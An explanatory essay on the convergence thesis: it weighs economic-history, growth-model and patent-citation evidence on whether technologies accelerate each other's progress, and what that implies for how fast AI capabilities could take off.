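# Do technologies speed up each other's progress? The evidence, and what it implies for the speed of AI takeoff

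## The claim that technologies reinforce one another

The convergence thesis is the claim that advances in different technologies reinforce one another, so that overall progress speeds up. For example, faster computers help biologists read genomes, new materials lead to better batteries, and better batteries make robots more useful. Economic historians, business strategists and futurists have each defended some version of the thesis. Forecasters of artificial intelligence also rely on it, often without naming it, when they argue about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some expect takeoff to last months and others decades, and they disagree partly about how strongly AI and related fields speed each other up.

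One such chain already forms a loop. Google's Gemini models depend on AI chips that the company designs itself, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and AI systems now help design those chips. *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes a system that arranges the blocks of a chip in hours, where engineers need weeks or months. Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three successive generations of TPU. A later system, AlphaEvolve, uses Gemini to write and test new algorithms. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%, and that engineers had put one of its circuit changes into an upcoming TPU. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that Google was regularly using the system to design the next TPUs.

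Better chips train better AI, which helps design better chips. Each link is a spillover, a gain in one field's progress that comes from another field's knowledge or tools. Together the links form a feedback loop, a chain of spillovers that leads back to where it began. It is much harder to establish whether the loop makes chips or AI improve *faster*. A 23% gain on one routine became a 1% gain overall because that routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports that one new chip has 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, but that figure includes every change to the chip and its system, such as a new network layout and a new on-chip engine. To find the loop's contribution, we would need to know how fast chips would have improved without AI's help and with the same spending on research, and then check whether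 the difference between that rate and the actual one grows from one generation to the next.

### Where the claim comes from

The term comes from Rosenberg's (1963) *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, a study of the American firms that made machines for cutting and shaping metal. Their customers sold very different goods (guns, sewing machines, bicycles, later cars) but faced many of the same problems in working metal, so a solution for one customer could serve another. Gunmakers were forging parts with dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers adopted the method in 1856. Albert Pope built his first bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine plant in Hartford. Lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle wheel hubs were later used to cut crankpins for locomotives. When demand for bicycles fell, some bicycle makers turned to cars.

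Rosenberg's cases suggest how technologies could reinforce one another. Specialist suppliers gather knowledge from many industries and sell it back to all of them. Bresnahan (2019) applies this analysis, first developed for machine tools, to computing and communications. Rosenberg's cases are good evidence that techniques spread between industries, but they don't show how much faster the bicycle or locomotive industry improved as a result.

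Later researchers used "convergence" more loosely. Sick and Bröring (2022) reviewed 120 articles in *Exploring the research landscape of convergence from a TIM [technology and innovation management] perspective* and found no consistent definition. Some scholars use "technology fusion" for what others call convergence. Most scholars describe a sequence in which separate sciences begin to cite each other, then technologies overlap, then markets do, and finally a new industry segment appears. In that literature, convergence means that fields draw closer together, which can happen without any of them progressing faster.

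A bolder version appeared in 2002 in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge and backed by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would merge because all four could work on matter at the scale of nanometres. The report was mostly a research agenda of visions and proposals from workshop participants, and it offered little that could test a claim about the speed of progress.

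The strongest claim about speed came from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line, his points curved upward. He estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (about 26% growth a year), every two years between 1950 and 1966 (about 41%), and every year by the time he wrote (100%).

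Kurzweil gave two reasons why technological progress accelerates. Each generation of tools helps build the next, and a technology that is doing well attracts more money and people. The second reason doesn't require spillover between technologies, since a field can speed up because its own research budget grows. The chart of 49 machines covers only computing, though Kurzweil wrote that progress also accelerates in many other technologies, from electronic to biological. For technology as a whole, he claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he supported this with the dates of milestones such as fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. That evidence is weak because people remember recent inventions in much more detail than ancient ones, so almost any list of milestones will cluster near the present.

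The best-known current version comes from business strategy. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, divides the process into "combination, convergence and compounding". Combination means integrating complementary technologies. Convergence, in the Forum's narrower sense, happens when a combination lets firms enter new value chains, the sequences of suppliers and producers that lead to a finished product. Compounding follows when wider adoption cuts costs, sets standards and makes further combinations possible. Firms that moved early then lose their edge because everyone can buy the now-standard technology, so they look for a new combination. The Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026) clarified that all three go on at once rather than in sequence, and that the end of one cycle starts the next. The Forum's *An expert's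 guide to innovation in 3C's* describes compounding more bluntly: "Each advance fuels the next, snowballing into massive change."

For the 2025 report, the Forum drew on its network of experts, case studies and a Capgemini survey of 2,000 senior executives in 18 countries. The researchers broke eight fields into 238 components, combined them, and kept only the combinations that industries were already using, which left 23 patterns. This is a sensible way to find promising business ideas but a poor way to find out how often combining technologies works, because it filters out the failures. For the second report, the team used expert interviews, workshops and case studies in 12 sectors (World Economic Forum, *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage*, 2026). In *Technology Convergence*, Damati and Kuang (2026) thank a working group that includes the chief executives of several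 fusion, robotics and AI companies. These people know their industries well, and many of them also sell the technologies.

Both reports are mainly about competitive advantage, meaning which firms will earn higher margins or enter new markets. A firm can gain an advantage while its whole industry improves at the same rate as before. The self-renewing cycle does not imply acceleration either. If every round of combination, convergence and compounding takes as long as the last and brings the same percentage gain, the growth rate stays constant.

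### Four claims under one name

Much of the confusion comes from running together four claims of very different strength.

1. Joint use: people use the technologies together, as when a robot carries a camera, a battery and an AI model.
2. Level spillover: progress in one technology gives another a one-time gain. Its level rises, and it then improves at its old rate.
3. Growth spillover: progress in one technology raises the other's rate of improvement, and the higher rate lasts.
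4. Acceleration: the rate of improvement itself keeps rising.

A hypothetical example shows how much these differ. Suppose a technology improves by 30% a year on its own, and then another field begins to help it.

| Claim | Yearly improvement with the other field's help | Level after 3 years (start = 1) | Level after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint use only | 30% | 2.20 | 13.8 |
| Level spillover, a single 10% gain | 30% | 2.42 | 15.2 |
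| Growth spillover | 33% | 2.35 | 17.3 |
| Acceleration, the rate rising by a tenth each year | 30% at first, 71% in the tenth year | 2.36 | 47.9 |

The three kinds of help are easy to tell apart after ten years, but after three they have produced almost the same result, and the one described by the weakest claim is slightly ahead. A short run of good results therefore cannot show which claim is true, and recent success stories are nearly always short runs. Nearly all the Forum's cases are evidence of joint use, and some are evidence of a level spillover. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time, taken alone, is also a level spillover. If AI systems deliver such savings year after year, and would not have done so before, that begins to look like a growth spillover.

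A fast AI takeoff needs at least a very large growth spillover. If AI would need ten years at today's rate to get from human level to far beyond it, doing so in one year would require progress ten times as fast. A one-time gain that doubled AI's level would save only the time that one doubling now takes. If AI systems took over most AI research and the pace rose tenfold and stayed there, takeoff would be fast without any further acceleration.

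The more dramatic forecasts assume that progress accelerates. Kurzweil cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" in which intelligent machines design their own successors. Each improvement would then speed up the search for the next. Economists call growth explosive when its percentage rate keeps rising, and in some models the growing quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil expected growth rates to become enormous but stay finite. Whether a feedback loop accelerates depends on how strong its spillovers are compared with the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.

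Takeoff also depends on a narrower feedback loop than the convergence thesis describes, one that runs through AI software, chips and the research that improves them. AI could take off quickly even if this loop didn't speed up farming or construction and the broad thesis failed for the economy as a whole. But AI research also needs factories, electricity and experiments, which can slow the loop down.

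### Why needing each other cuts both ways

When two technologies need each other, improving one makes the other more valuable, which speeds progress, but the slower one limits what the faster one can deliver.

If a research project needs 50 hours of computing followed by 50 hours of laboratory work, doubling the speed of the laboratory saves 25 hours and makes the whole project 1.33 times as fast. If computing becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 55 hours. Doubling the speed of the laboratory then cuts that to 30 hours, making the project 1.83 times as fast. Progress in computing has made faster laboratory equipment a much better investment, which is the optimistic part of the convergence thesis. But a second tenfold gain in computing would only cut the project from 55 hours to 50.5. The laboratory has become a bottleneck, meaning a slowly improving input that is hard to replace and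 limits the gains from faster-improving ones.

Some technologies could not advance until others did. Rosenberg notes that ball bearings need hardened balls of identical size and almost perfect roundness, which only grinding machines could make. Electric cars were held back for much longer. The World Economic Forum recounts in its 2026 preface that they appeared in the late nineteenth century, then stalled for decades because batteries were poor and nobody had built the charging, manufacturing and maintenance that everyday drivers need. Better motors or bodywork would have helped little. Once batteries became cheap, every other part of the car was worth more.

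Bottlenecks need not be permanent, since they tend to attract money and talent. But more spending helps with some far more than others, and it hardly changes the time a cell culture takes to grow.

### Three kinds of data

Most of the quantitative evidence on these questions comes from patents, productivity statistics and records of falling costs.

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publishing how the invention works. Patent offices sort patents into technical classes, and each patent lists earlier ones that bear on it. Researchers use those lists to build a patent citation network, which maps how often patents in one field cite patents in another. If battery patents begin to cite chemistry patents more often, battery inventors are probably borrowing more from chemistry. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, says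 that economic historians often measure invention by counting patents, while business historians use the records of firms, and he argues for using both. Patent data are imperfect because companies keep many inventions secret, patent others for legal reasons, and receive citations from examiners to work their engineers never read. Citations are evidence that two fields are linked, but finding out whether the link sped up progress in either one takes separate data.

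Total factor productivity is output per unit of combined labour and capital, the usual measure of technical progress in an industry or an economy. Economists calculate its growth as the part of output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Suppose an industry's output grows by 3% a year, its capital by 3% and its hours of work by 1.5%, and that capital makes up a third of its costs and labour two thirds. The extra capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth and the extra labour for another, so the remaining point is productivity growth. Rosenberg began his study from early calculations of this kind, by Robert Solow and Moses Abramovitz, which attributed far more of the rise in American incomes to technical change than to growth in capital and labour. Because the measure is a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other figures, and it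 can miss improvements in quality that prices do not reflect.

Under an experience curve, also called Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the percentage is 20, a product that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. The Forum's 2025 report gives a 90% fall in battery costs over 15 years, or about 14% a year. On a 20% curve, a fall that large takes a little more than ten doublings, which brings cumulative output to roughly 1,300 times its original level. Cost records like these are often long and fairly precise, which makes them useful for checking whether a technology's yearly improvement has sped up. But they do not separate the sources of the gain, because the curve would look the same whether battery makers learned from their own production or bought better machines and chemicals from other industries.

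## When mutual spillovers produce acceleration

A small model from growth economics shows how strong spillovers must be to overcome the rising difficulty of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for a network of research fields and applies it to AI. The two-field version needs only school algebra and is easiest to understand by starting with one field.

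### One technology on its own

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the computing a chip delivers per dollar, and let L be the research effort behind it, such as the number of engineers. The model assumes that the technology's yearly growth rate, g, is

g = δ · L / A^β

Here δ is a constant for how productive the engineers are, and β measures diminishing returns to research, meaning how much more research each improvement needs than the last. Economists call this effect "fishing out", because researchers tend to catch the easy ideas first. If β is 1, then once the level has doubled, it takes twice as many engineers to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. The economist Chad Jones introduced a model of this type in 1995, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

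Suppose β is 1, the number of engineers never changes, and the technology starts out growing at 4% a year. The first doubling takes 25 years and the second takes 50, as the growth rate falls towards zero.

Growth can continue if research effort grows too, at some yearly rate n. The difficulty term, A^β, rises at β times g. Growth is steady when difficulty and effort rise at the same pace, so n = βg, and

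g = n / β = r · n

The letter r stands for returns to research, the number of doublings of the technology's level that one doubling of research effort buys. With β at 1, r is also 1, and effort growing by 4% a year gives 4% growth. With β at 0.5, r is 2 and growth is 8%. (In fuller versions of the model, twice as many researchers do less than twice the work because they duplicate one another. That lowers r and leaves the rest of the argument alone.)

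This steady rate is stable. If a lucky run pushed growth from 4% to 8% while effort kept growing by 4%, difficulty would rise twice as fast as effort, and growth would slide back to 4%. So a technology with β above zero cannot explode on its own while its research effort grows at a constant rate, and a higher r only raises the steady rate.

### Two technologies that help each other

Now add a second technology, and let the level of each raise the productivity of research in the other:

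g₁ = δ₁ · L₁ · A₂^φ₁₂ / A₁^β₁

g₂ = δ₂ · L₂ · A₁^φ₂₁ / A₂^β₂

The first subscript of φ is the field that receives the help, and the second is the field that gives it. If φ₁₂ is 0.5, a 1% rise in the level of technology 2 lets the same researchers in field 1 progress about 0.5% faster, so a growth rate of 4% would become 4.02%.

Growth in field 1 is steady when its own rising difficulty, β₁g₁, equals the growth of its research effort plus the growing help from field 2: β₁g₁ = n₁ + φ₁₂g₂. Dividing by β₁, and doing the same for field 2, gives

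g₁ = r₁n₁ + s₁₂g₂

g₂ = r₂n₂ + s₂₁g₁

where s₁₂ = φ₁₂/β₁ and s₂₁ = φ₂₁/β₂. These are the spillover strengths. If s₁₂ is 0.5, each extra percentage point of growth in technology 2 eventually adds half a point to growth in technology 1. The division by β matters a great deal. A borrowed tool with a φ of 0.5 has a strength of 0.5 in a field where β is 1, but a strength of 2 where β is 0.25, because in that field the extra progress makes later progress only a little harder.

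Substituting the second equation into the first gives the steady growth rate:

g₁ = (r₁n₁ + s₁₂r₂n₂) / (1 − s₁₂s₂₁)

The formula for g₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. As the product s₁₂s₂₁ approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the steady rates grow without limit. If the product is 1 or more and research effort is growing, no positive steady rate exists.

This analysis leaves out growth in research effort, which only adds to the speed. Field 1 speeds up when the help it receives grows faster than its own difficulty, that is, when g₁ < s₁₂g₂. Likewise, field 2 speeds up when g₂ < s₂₁g₁. Together, these conditions require g₁ < s₁₂s₂₁g₁, which is possible only if the product s₁₂s₂₁ exceeds 1. Above that threshold, the two growth rates settle into a ratio at which both keep rising, and in the equations they reach infinity at a finite date, even though each field alone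 has diminishing returns.

### A worked example

Take two identical fields. Research effort in each grows by 4% a year, r is 1, and the spillover strength is the same number, s, in both directions. The formula becomes

g = 4% / (1 − s)

With no spillovers, both fields grow at 4%. When the spillover parameter s is 0.5, they grow at 8%, and when it is 0.9, they grow at 40%. When s is 1, there is no steady growth rate.

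Growth from spillovers can be added up in rounds. With s at 0.5, each field's own 4% growth adds 2 points to the other's, which adds 1 point back, then half a point, and so on, for a total of 8% in each field. With s at 0.9, the rounds are 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, which shrink so slowly that they add up to 40%. With s at 1, every round is as large as the last, so the sum has no limit.

Near the threshold, growth is very sensitive to s. It is 27% when s is 0.85 and 80% when s is 0.95. An estimate of 0.9, give or take 0.15, would be consistent with anything from 16% growth to an explosion.

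The two spillovers need not be equally strong. Suppose field 1 gains 3 percentage points of growth for every point of growth in field 2, while field 2 gains only 0.2 points in return. The product is 0.6, so growth is steady, at 40% in field 1 and 12% in field 2. Raising the weaker spillover from 0.2 to 0.4 takes the product to 1.2, and growth keeps accelerating. We therefore can't infer much about acceleration from one very strong spillover until somebody has also measured the spillover in the other direction.

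If there is no return link, s₂₁ is zero, so the product s₁₂s₂₁ is zero however large s₁₂ is. With s₁₂ at 3, field 1 would grow at 16% a year instead of 4%, and it would stay at 16%. Gunmakers' forging methods reached sewing-machine makers in the 1850s, but a one-way transfer could not have made either industry accelerate without end. The one exception is a field that borrows from another that is already accelerating without end for other reasons.

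### Many technologies

With more than two fields, help can return to a field through a chain of others, such as from computing to materials to batteries and back to computing, so multiplying pairs of spillover strengths is not enough. The general method is to put every spillover strength in a matrix, with a row for each field that receives help and a column for each field that gives it. Growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds 1.

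Suppose every field gets one extra point of growth and passes growth on to the others at the rates in the table, and they pass it on in turn. After many rounds, the total typically changes by about the same factor each time, and that factor is the largest eigenvalue. If it is 0.8, each round is 20% smaller than the last and the rounds add up to a finite boost. If it is 1.2, each round is bigger than the last. In a chain that never returns to its start, the rounds stop at the end of the chain and the eigenvalue is zero. With two fields, extra growth takes two rounds to return to the field where it started, so the eigenvalue is the square root of s₁₂s₂₁, which exceeds 1 when the product does.

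The general rule provides the best argument for the convergence thesis, because it implies that many weak spillovers can together produce explosive growth. Suppose each point of growth in one field adds 0.3 points to growth in every other field in a group. The product for any two fields is 0.09, far below the threshold. Under the same assumptions as before, two such fields grow at 5.7% a year, three at 10% and four at 40%, and five grow explosively.

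That result assumes that a field helped by four others gains as much from each as it would from a single one, which may not be true. *Growth and scale effects* (Li 2002) points to evidence that firms absorb outside knowledge only if they invest in research of their own, so the strength of spillovers depends partly on how much firms spend on research. Engineers who must keep up with four outside fields may learn less from each.

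Li's paper is also an early version of the model. It has two kinds of research, one that adds new varieties of goods and one that improves their quality, and each helps the other. Li found that steady growth rates generally depend only on the spillover terms and on population growth, which sets the growth in the number of researchers. Moving a larger share of workers into research changes long-run growth only if two pairs of parameters match exactly, and with k technologies the model needs at least k such matches. Li looked only for steady paths, so the result does not rule out explosive ones.

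Some models of innovation place the economy exactly on the threshold. The main model in Liu and Ma's *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021) has steady growth with a fixed number of scientists, which requires spillovers to exactly offset diminishing returns. This assumption suits their question of how best to divide scientists among fields, but it means the model cannot show which side of the threshold the real economy is on.

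### Loops through money, machines and AI researchers

The examples so far have assumed that research effort grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the technologies. Kurzweil argued that successful technologies attract more money and people, and Davidson and colleagues include a similar channel, in which higher output pays for more research. This feedback makes explosive growth easier to reach. In the example of two identical fields, with r at 1 and s at 0.6, suppose that each extra point of growth also makes research budgets grow half a point faster. The test is now whether 0.6 plus 0.5 exceeds 1, and it does. Davidson and colleagues conclude that growth explodes when the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

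The same rule covers a loop between ideas and capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. Better ideas raise output, people invest part of the output in more machines, and machines that do research produce more ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the condition, and it is again a product of two strengths:

- From ideas to capital, the strength is the percentage by which 1% better ideas raise output, divided by the share of production tasks that people still do.
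- From capital to ideas, it is the share of research tasks that machines do, divided by β.

Suppose machines do half of both kinds of task and β is 0.5. Growth is then explosive if 1% better ideas raise output by more than 0.5%. If machines did three quarters of the research tasks, a rise of more than a third of a percent would be enough. Automation can therefore push an economy over the threshold with no change in how quickly ideas get harder to find. (The condition appeared in a 2019 book chapter with an error in its proof. The economist Phil Trammell found the error and wrote a correct proof, and in December 2025 ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced the shorter one in Jones's note.)

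When AI systems do all the research on AI software, the loop consists of one technology speeding up its own progress. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour that the same computers can supply, so the software's level replaces L in the first equation. The strength of the software's spillover to itself is then 1/β, which is r. A common rule in writing about AI takeoff, that progress accelerates if r exceeds 1, comes from this result. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) applies the rule to systems whose outputs become their inputs. The rule does not apply to a technology that people develop, where an r of 3 only means that the technology improves three times as fast as research effort grows.

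The equations also treat each improvement as available at once, whereas a better chip takes years to design and manufacture. Forethought's 2026 paper shows why the delay matters, using an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and infinitely many fit into four years. But if each round of improvement takes at least a month, no more than twelve fit into a year, and chip speed stays finite however much each round adds. If each round raises speed by the same proportion, growth speeds up until the rounds stop getting shorter, then holds steady at a much higher rate. The infinite value is best read as a sign that some limit outside the model will stop the acceleration first, though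 progress could still be extremely fast before then.

### What each regime looks like in data

The model gives three patterns to look for, one each for a level spillover, a growth spillover and acceleration.

- A one-time jump. The helping field receives a single permanent increase in research effort, say 10%. With r at 1 and a one-way strength of 0.5, the borrowing field ends up about 5% above its old path.
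- A faster constant rate. The helping field grows faster for good, or a new link opens while it is growing. On a logarithmic chart, the borrowing field's line becomes steeper and then straight again.
- A rising rate. The loop is above the threshold, and the line on a logarithmic chart keeps bending upwards.

World population before 2000 fits the third pattern. According to Forethought's 2025 note, the first doubling from 200 million took about 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40. More people produced more food and more ideas about farming, which supported more people. Population growth has since slowed. According to the note, all acceleration is one part of an S-curve, which flattens once returns to research fall far enough.

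The second and third patterns can look alike for decades, though they differ in principle. Suppose the two identical fields each grow at 4% a year on their own and then begin to help each other. The table shows each field's growth rate, with β = 1 and continuous compounding.

| Years after the link opens | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1.0 | s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
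| 10 | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 7.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| 30 | 6.1% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 17.3% |
| 50 | 7.0% | 18.0% | 29.6% | 81.9% |
| Eventually | steady at 8% | steady at 40% | rises without limit, doubling every 17 years | infinite in year 60 |

After ten years, the loop with s at 0.9 is growing at 5.7% and the loop with s at 1.1 at 6.3%. Growth has sped up the whole time in both, though the first loop will end in steady growth and the second is explosive. Every loop in the table speeds up at first, because spillovers need time to build up.

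The two fields' growth rates also match in every column, so the correlation between them is perfect both when s is 0.5 and when s is 1.1, and it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Two fields that did not help each other could show the same correlation if a third cause, such as cheaper computers or a research boom, sped up both. Liu and Ma deal with this problem in patent data by using differences in tax breaks for research, which push one field's research up or down for reasons unrelated to the other fields.

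A sharper test is whether the percentage rise in the growth rate shrinks or grows from one decade to the next. With s at 0.9, the growth rate rises by 42% in the first decade, 39% in the second and 36% in the third. With s at 1.1, it rises by 57%, 62% and 70%. Few technologies have records good enough to show such a difference, and a change in the growth of research budgets could hide or imitate it.

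Even perfect records would not settle the matter without assumptions about the future. Forethought's 2026 paper gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next. If the pattern continues, growth speeds up forever, but the measure never reaches infinity at any finite date. Whether a process reaches infinity at a finite date depends on its whole future course, including how far returns to research fall and how short the loop can become, and a few years of measurements cover only part of that course. The measurements are still evidence, since an s measured well above 1 makes continued acceleration more likely. To measure s, researchers have to estimate the spillover in each direction separately, along with β in each field.

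## Patent citations: whether fields that borrow from fast-moving fields grow faster

Several groups of researchers have used patent citations to test whether a field produces more patents when the fields it cites are growing quickly. It usually does. It is harder to tell whether this comes from spillovers or from booms that related fields share.

### How to read a citation network

Researchers build a citation network by calculating what share of each field's citations go to every field, including itself. When a battery patent cites a chemistry patent, the battery inventor has probably used the chemist's work, so knowledge flows from the cited field to the citing field. Economists call the cited field "upstream" and the citing field "downstream".

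Suppose patents in field A make 100 citations, of which 50 go to A's own earlier patents, 30 to field B and 20 to field C. Leaving out A's citations to itself, A takes 60% of its borrowed knowledge from B and 40% from C. If patenting grows by 10% a year in B and 5% in C, the weighted average growth of A's sources is 8% a year. The studies test whether A grows faster when that average is higher.

Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) point out in *A new mapping of technological interdependence* that citation habits vary between fields and over time, and that some companies leave out earlier patents for strategic reasons. Carnabuci argues in *The Ecology of Technological Progress* that the citations patent examiners add do little harm here, because they make a map of the links between whole fields more complete, even though they mislead anyone who wants to know what a particular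 inventor had read.

*Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) builds such a map from 1.8 million US patents. Most citations come from the same detailed class as the patent they cite. The share is 62% one year after invention and 51% after ten years. The map also changes slowly. The citation shares in one decade have a correlation of more than 0.9 with those in the next, and of more than 0.8 with those two decades later, although the period (1975 to 2004) included the spread of the personal computer and the internet. Many links are stronger in one direction than the other. For example, patents on computer peripherals draw more on computer communications than the other way round. This matters because the strength of a feedback loop depends on the links in both directions.

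### Predicting a field's patents from the fields upstream

Acemoglu and colleagues used data up to 1994 to measure how often patents in each field cited those in every other field in each of the ten years after invention. Then they predicted the number of patents in each field for every year from 1995 to 2004. To predict a field's patents in 1997, for example, they multiplied the number of patents filed in 1990 in each field it cites by the usual citation rate after seven years, did the same for the other nine lags, and added up the results. The main version left out a field's own earlier patents.

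The predictions explained 55% of the variation in patenting levels among 36 broad fields. Much of that is unsurprising, because big fields tend to stay big and to cite other big fields. A more informative test compares each field with its own long-run average, after removing the ups and downs that all fields share, to see whether it files unusually many patents in years when it has unusually much upstream work to build on. The predictions explained 14% of the variation in that test.

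The convergence thesis is about changes in speed, so the 14% is the more relevant figure, and it implies that most of a field's ups and downs have other causes. The estimated response also shrank as Acemoglu and colleagues used finer patent classes and looked at growth instead of levels.

| Test | Extra patents in a field when the upstream prediction is 10% higher |
|---|---|
| 36 broad fields, levels | 8% |
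| 36 broad fields, compared with their own average | 8.5% |
| 353 detailed classes, compared with their own average | 3–4% |
| 353 detailed classes, ten-year totals, allowing for past patents | 3.5% |
| The same, but explaining only growth since the previous decade | 1% |

For example, patenting in chemical coatings and in nuclear and X-ray technology ran at similar rates from 1975 to 1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of its borrowed knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings drew a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next decade, patenting grew much more in miscellaneous chemicals than in electrical measuring. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

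The spillovers were also local, coming mainly from the ten upstream classes that a field cited most. When the patenting predicted from those ten classes was 10% higher, actual patenting was about 3% higher. The effect of the other classes was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues then sorted upstream patents into six very broad subject categories, such as "chemicals" and "computers and communications". Fields gained from upstream patenting in their own category, but the estimated effect of patenting in other categories was almost exactly zero.

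That fits poorly with the convergence thesis, whose usual examples join computing to biology or materials to energy. But sorting by subject is cruder than ranking by citations, and it may miss some important distant links. Nearly half of the citations to a field's ten main sources go from one broad category to another.

The results held after dropping any one of the 36 fields, but they depended on keeping at least some of the computer and communications fields. The evidence therefore depends heavily on one episode, the computing boom of the 1990s.

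### One number for the whole network

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, came closest to measuring where the economy stands in relation to the threshold for explosive growth. They used 9.83 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017, with more than 91 million citations, in about 650 fields. Their equation for the new knowledge that field i produces in a year is

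new knowledge in i = θᵢ · Rᵢ^α · K₁^(b·Wᵢ₁) · K₂^(b·Wᵢ₂) · … · K_N^(b·Wᵢ_N)

K is a field's stock of knowledge, meaning all its patents so far. R is its research effort, and α measures how much new knowledge more effort yields. Wᵢⱼ is the share of field i's citations that go to field j, and θᵢ allows some fields to be easier than others. The number b is the same for every field. If all the stocks of knowledge were 1% larger, the same researchers would produce b% more new patents. (Pichler and colleagues write it as β, which here already stands for diminishing returns.)

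This is the two-way spillover model with citation shares in place of separate spillover strengths. Dividing by Kᵢ gives the field's growth rate, and then

- diminishing returns in field i are β = 1 − b·Wᵢᵢ
- the spillover strength from field j to field i is s = b·Wᵢⱼ / (1 − b·Wᵢᵢ)

If b is 0.9 and half of a field's citations go to itself, β is 0.55 and the strengths from all other fields add up to about 0.82. Because each field's shares add up to 1, the whole network reaches the threshold exactly when b is 1.

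Pichler and colleagues estimated b at 0.85 from one-year growth rates, 0.93 from five-year rates and 0.94 from ten-year rates. All three are below the threshold of 1, which implies steady growth, but the rate of that growth depends on how close b is to 1. If research effort grows at the same rate in every field, knowledge grows in the long run at that rate times α, times a multiplier of 1/(1 − b). The multiplier is about 7 when b is 0.85 and about 17 when b is 0.94. It would be about 3.3 if b were 0.7.

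The multiplier also includes the help each field gets from its own past work, so it measures more than borrowing between fields. The equation cannot show whether borrowing raises overall growth. In the paper's two-field example, research effort grows by 2% a year in one field and 5% in the other. Without links, knowledge grows at the same rates. If each field relies half on itself and half on the other, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%. The link speeds up the slow field and slows the fast one, but the average stays at 3.5%. This is because each field's shares always add up to 1, so a field that borrows more from others must rely less on itself.

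Some of the implications are hard to believe. Taken literally, the one-year estimates imply that faster growth in research on medical diagnosis and surgery would increase patents on multipurpose hand tools more than faster growth in hand-tool research would. Hand-tool patents do cite that medical class heavily, but a citation share is a rough guide to how much one field's progress depends on another's.

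### Random networks and forecasts

Pichler and colleagues ran two checks on whether the network contains real information. In the first, they calculated, for each year, the correlation between each field's growth and the average growth of the fields it cites. Then they shuffled the network 1,000 times, so that each field kept the same set of citation shares but the shares pointed to randomly chosen fields. The correlation was close to zero in the shuffled networks. In the real one it was clearly positive for growth over one, five and ten years, meaning that faster-growing fields tended to cite faster-growing fields, and it tended to strengthen over the decades.

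As a second check, they fitted the network model to data from 1947 to 2002 and predicted the number of patents in every field for each year from 2003 to 2017. For comparison, they forecast each field from its own history alone using ARIMA, a standard statistical method. The gain is ARIMA's percentage error minus the network model's. For example, if ARIMA missed by 80% and the network model by 52%, the gain would be 28 percentage points.

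| | Neighbours' future growth known | Neighbours' future growth unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fields with a better forecast on average | 86% | 63% |
| Fields with a significantly better forecast | 69% | 41% |
| Fields with a significantly worse forecast | 6% | 18% |

The larger gain comes from information that no forecaster would have at the time. That gain was about 3 points in the first year and peaked at about 63 points in 2009, during a global economic crisis. Knowing how related fields had fared in the crisis would have improved forecasts even if there were no spillovers between fields.

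The 20-point gain is more impressive because the forecasts used only information available in 2002. Pichler and colleagues combined each field's own growth term with those of the fields it cites, the fields those cite, and the fields cited one step further on. Averaging like this improves many forecasts, because one field's past growth is a noisy guide to its trend and the growth of similar fields helps to reduce the noise. It would work whether the fields helped one another or merely had similar prospects.

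### Spillovers or shared booms

Shared booms are a serious problem for the estimate of b. Suppose there were no spillovers, but the patent office granted 10% more patents in every field one year and 10% fewer the next. Each field's growth would match that of the fields it cites, and the model could fit this only by setting b to 1. Real fields also have their own ups and downs, but these largely cancel out in an average over many cited fields, so the estimate would stay high.

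Pichler and colleagues' main equation gives each field its own constant but has no term for years that are good or bad for all fields. They also date patents by publication, so the patent office's speed affects the data. Shared ups and downs alone could produce estimates of 0.85 to 0.94. The shuffled-network test avoids this problem because it compares fields within the same year, but it can't rule out a boom limited to a group of related fields, such as all of electronics.

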